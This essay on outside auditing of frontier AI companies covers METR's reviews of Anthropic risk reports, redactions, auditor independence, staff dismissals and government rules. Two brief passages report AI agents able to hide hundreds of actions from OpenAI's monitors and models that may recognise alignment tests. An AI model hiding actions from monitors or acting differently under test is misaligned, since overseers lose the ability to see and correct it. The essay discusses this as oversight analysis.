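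A company could still cheat by publishing ten fingerprints, one for each pass mark from 1% to 10%, and later revealing only the one its model met. To prevent this, it would have to register a single fingerprint for each test and promise to reveal the document by a set date. The company could also run the test in secret before registering anything. Liang and colleagues' procedure prevents that too, because an outside auditor sets the acceptable score, and doesn't choose the questions until the company has fixed the model.

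None of this makes a vague threshold precise. A timestamp can show that OpenAI's rule contained the words "sufficiently minimize" at a given time, but not what the company takes them to mean.

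## What can outside auditors check, and what have they found?

Suppose the delivery company promises that its robot will average no more than three close passes a day, and that a safety officer will approve each new version after 100 days of tests. An outside auditor could check whether the company followed this procedure, whether its measurements are sound, or whether three close passes a day is acceptable at all. If the robot's cameras miss one close pass in five, a recorded average of 2.8 means a true average of 3.5, so the company could pass an audit of its procedure but would fail an audit of its measurements.

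### Three audits and the access they need

| Audit | Question about the robot | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Did the company run 100 days of tests, and did the officer approve the results before release? | Dated records of tests and approvals, and staff who can confirm them |
| Evidence | Does the robot really average three close passes or fewer? | The robot, the raw footage, the training and test records, and the staff who ran the tests |
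| Tolerability | Is an average of three acceptable? | Sound evidence, and a standard set by someone other than the company |

An auditor of AI models can find a bad argument with little more than the company's own report. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used its model. METR objected to the sample size, how coarse the questions were and how Anthropic had framed them.

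The February report also drew on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Readers could therefore see that the argument was weak but could not tell whether the missing evidence would have made it convincing.

An auditor who can query a model can measure its capabilities and how often it refuses dangerous requests. But the auditor can query only the models that a company makes available, and queries reveal little about what the company's monitoring system misses.

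Some checks require auditors to see internal systems. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

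Auditors can use training records to check other things, such as whether a developer penalised a model's written reasoning or trained it on questions like those in a test. Cryptographic proofs can help show that the records are genuine, but auditors still have to know which records matter.

Employees can help auditors decide which documents to read. Suppose a company produces 10,000 relevant documents in three months, the auditors have time to read 500, and only one reveals a serious problem. If the auditors choose at random, they have a 5% chance of reading that document. An employee who knows about the problem could direct them to it.

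Auditors cannot determine from access alone whether a risk is tolerable. Britain's nuclear inspectors can compare a plant's risk with published bands, but an auditor at an AI company that has published no maximum risk can only give an opinion.

### What the companies' policies promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. For the first, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer might find that a Risk Report came out late, or that fewer than the promised 200 employees received the unredacted version. The reviewer would not find that Anthropic had underestimated a risk, because the review covers only procedure.

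The other review examines the Risk Reports. Reviewers receive everything in a report except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They comment on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They also judge the redactions in the public version, including whether the removed material is relevant to any of their disagreements.

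Reviewers can also dispute Anthropic's case that the benefits of its models justify the risks. But Anthropic's leaders approve the report before it goes to the reviewers, who then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to change the process so that reviewers finish before its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust consider the report.

Anthropic has to arrange this review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions remove information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

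Under the first condition, Anthropic's own verdict on the threshold determines whether an outsider has to check that verdict. If Anthropic wrongly believed that a model was below the threshold, the policy would not require the review that might correct the mistake. The trust can close this gap by requesting a review. The trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, although Anthropic voluntarily gave parts of that report to outside reviewers.

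Anthropic has considered the threshold met since November, so the next report it heavily redacts should require a full review. But the wording leaves some doubt, because Anthropic's judgement was about future models, while the review requirement depends on the models a report covers.

OpenAI commits to less. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it "may" ask outside experts to test a model, to stress-test the safeguards of a model approaching a new risk tier, or to advise its internal safety group on a proposed release. OpenAI itself will assess the framework at least once every 12 months. Outside auditors examine its information security under general industry standards, which cover matters such as who can access the model's weights, but not whether the model is safe to release.

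Google's framework leaves both the safety case and the final judgement of risk to Google's own staff.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence mostly clear but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised them as tests.

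These reviews mostly assessed a case that Anthropic had written. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR instead used the company's own data to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and the company's use of AI.

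METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) applies its estimate of doubled speed only to well-specified tasks. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Reading that interval loosely as a spread of likely values gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

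The figure also depends on the method of calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because earlier measurements understated the capabilities of Anthropic's models, which would exaggerate their later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

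METR listed further reasons for doubt, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate how much more useful the models have become. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

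METR considered Anthropic's most dramatic figure very weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR discounted the estimate because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Accepting the polls would have meant reporting a far larger acceleration than the benchmarks supported.

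### The gap in the August report

METR used the same access to check the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than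 two".

Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was. Readers needed both facts to see that the company might already have crossed the threshold. An auditor could have found this omission by comparing the two versions of the report, without eleven weeks of internal data.

Despite the omission, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had crossed an "early warning threshold". The two conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the danger is high.

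Audits can also go out of date quickly. By the time METR published its review on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, one in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express.

### What readers can check, and what they must trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. It let METR share its broadest conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR could say that evidence had been removed, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

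Readers can check some of the reasoning by comparing METR's figures with the policy's threshold, and can see that a different choice of method or models would change the answer. They can also test Anthropic's released models, but these give weaker evidence of acceleration. thezvi notes that released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. The case for sustained acceleration depends on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

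METR's forecast is even harder to check. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident in the conclusion. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see why METR's understanding changed or judge whether its conclusion is sound.

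Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the acceleration would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster. The second reason is a plausible safety concern, since faster progress elsewhere is one of METR's worries. But both reasons favor redaction, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have redacted for safety alone.

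METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A second auditor with the same access could reduce this reliance without revealing anything to rivals. If it worked separately and also estimated a figure near 2, readers would have more reason to trust the estimate, while an estimate of 1.2 would show that the figure depended heavily on who had looked at the evidence.

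### Who pays and who chooses

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It is funded by donations, and METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, so it should be able to keep operating if any one company stops cooperating. It still needs a company's permission to see internal data, and a company that dislikes one assessment may decline to arrange another.

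Anthropic's policy addresses the more obvious conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and anyone above them in the organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also must not have a relative, partner or housemate at Anthropic. The policy warns against using reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

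Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. Letting a company choose can undermine an audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and a company privately consults ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves the model is about 65%. The company could then publish that approval and omit the other nine opinions. To prevent this, the company would have to name its auditor in advance and let that auditor publish whatever it finds.

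### Who controls what the auditor publishes

The terms of METR's recent work have varied widely:

| Work | What METR could see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some staff | METR could publish only a broad summary, and could not separately disclose OpenAI's redactions |
| Review of misalignment in Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
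| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, August–October 2026 | Internal data, the private report and staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Anthropic has no veto and can redact only narrow categories, and METR may criticise its redactions |

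A company may have the right to veto a review without using it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they changed none of their conclusions before publication and that Anthropic made no redactions. But a company with a veto can stop an unfavourable review from appearing at all, so the published reviews could be more favourable, on average, than the full set.

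OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, and the public received the summary. Some secrecy makes sense, because a full description of the weaknesses could have helped an attacker or an AI agent exploit them. But that is less of a reason to hide the fact that something was redacted, which METR and Redwood expect to be able to disclose in future.

Anthropic's newest terms are the most open of the four. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three-tier system they belong to. Reviewers in the lowest tier examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing what the August report says about chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, where six of its staff have Anthropic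 computers, office space and access to internal tools. Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits.

Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because bank examiners work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Bank examiners also answer to a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

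The companies worry most that auditors will leak trade secrets, and they have some reason to. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Auditors will become more attractive targets as they receive more secrets from more companies.

### When staff talk to auditors

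On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

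The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone can have a legitimate reason to talk to an auditor and still disclose something the rules forbid. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell auditors, including things they are free to share.

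Clear rules would make such disputes less likely. CNA reports that five days after OpenAI's announcement, METR proposed that developers let auditors interview staff in private. *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told its employees they can share information, except in the restricted categories, with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Employees who follow that rule should not have to guess whether a conversation is allowed.

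### What governments require

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

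The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies. It contains four duties:

1. Set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do and how they behave.
2. Give an internal team the authority to make those controls work.
3. Have an outside auditor evaluate whether the company has done both.
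4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and examine the auditor's reports.

The accord's deadlines appear to be based on duties in the Joint Commitment. The team and the auditor due in December correspond to the second and third duties, and the standards due in January would specify what the first requires.

Companies may choose their own auditors, who need no government licence. Cato welcomes this as a way to avoid the usual problems of government licensing, but it also lets companies look for a lenient auditor. Cato also asks who will decide whether controls are "robust". The January standards may settle this, but an auditor who starts in December will have no minimum standard to apply for the first month.

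It is also unclear what happens to a company that fails its audit. Cato points out that the document doesn't specify the government's powers or the possible penalties. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that breaks a public promise, but a developer that never signed has made no such promise.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models without an invitation, which METR needs. Since that date it has also been able to restrict the models' access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

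Neither the American nor the European system requires an outside auditor to judge whether a company's risk threshold is acceptable. Under the American commitments, auditors have to examine a company's controls and the team that runs them. They could truthfully report that the controls worked as intended even if the company had knowingly accepted a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe. In Europe, the Commission can test a model and challenge a company's case for it, but the Code of Practice lets each company choose and justify the level of risk it will accept.
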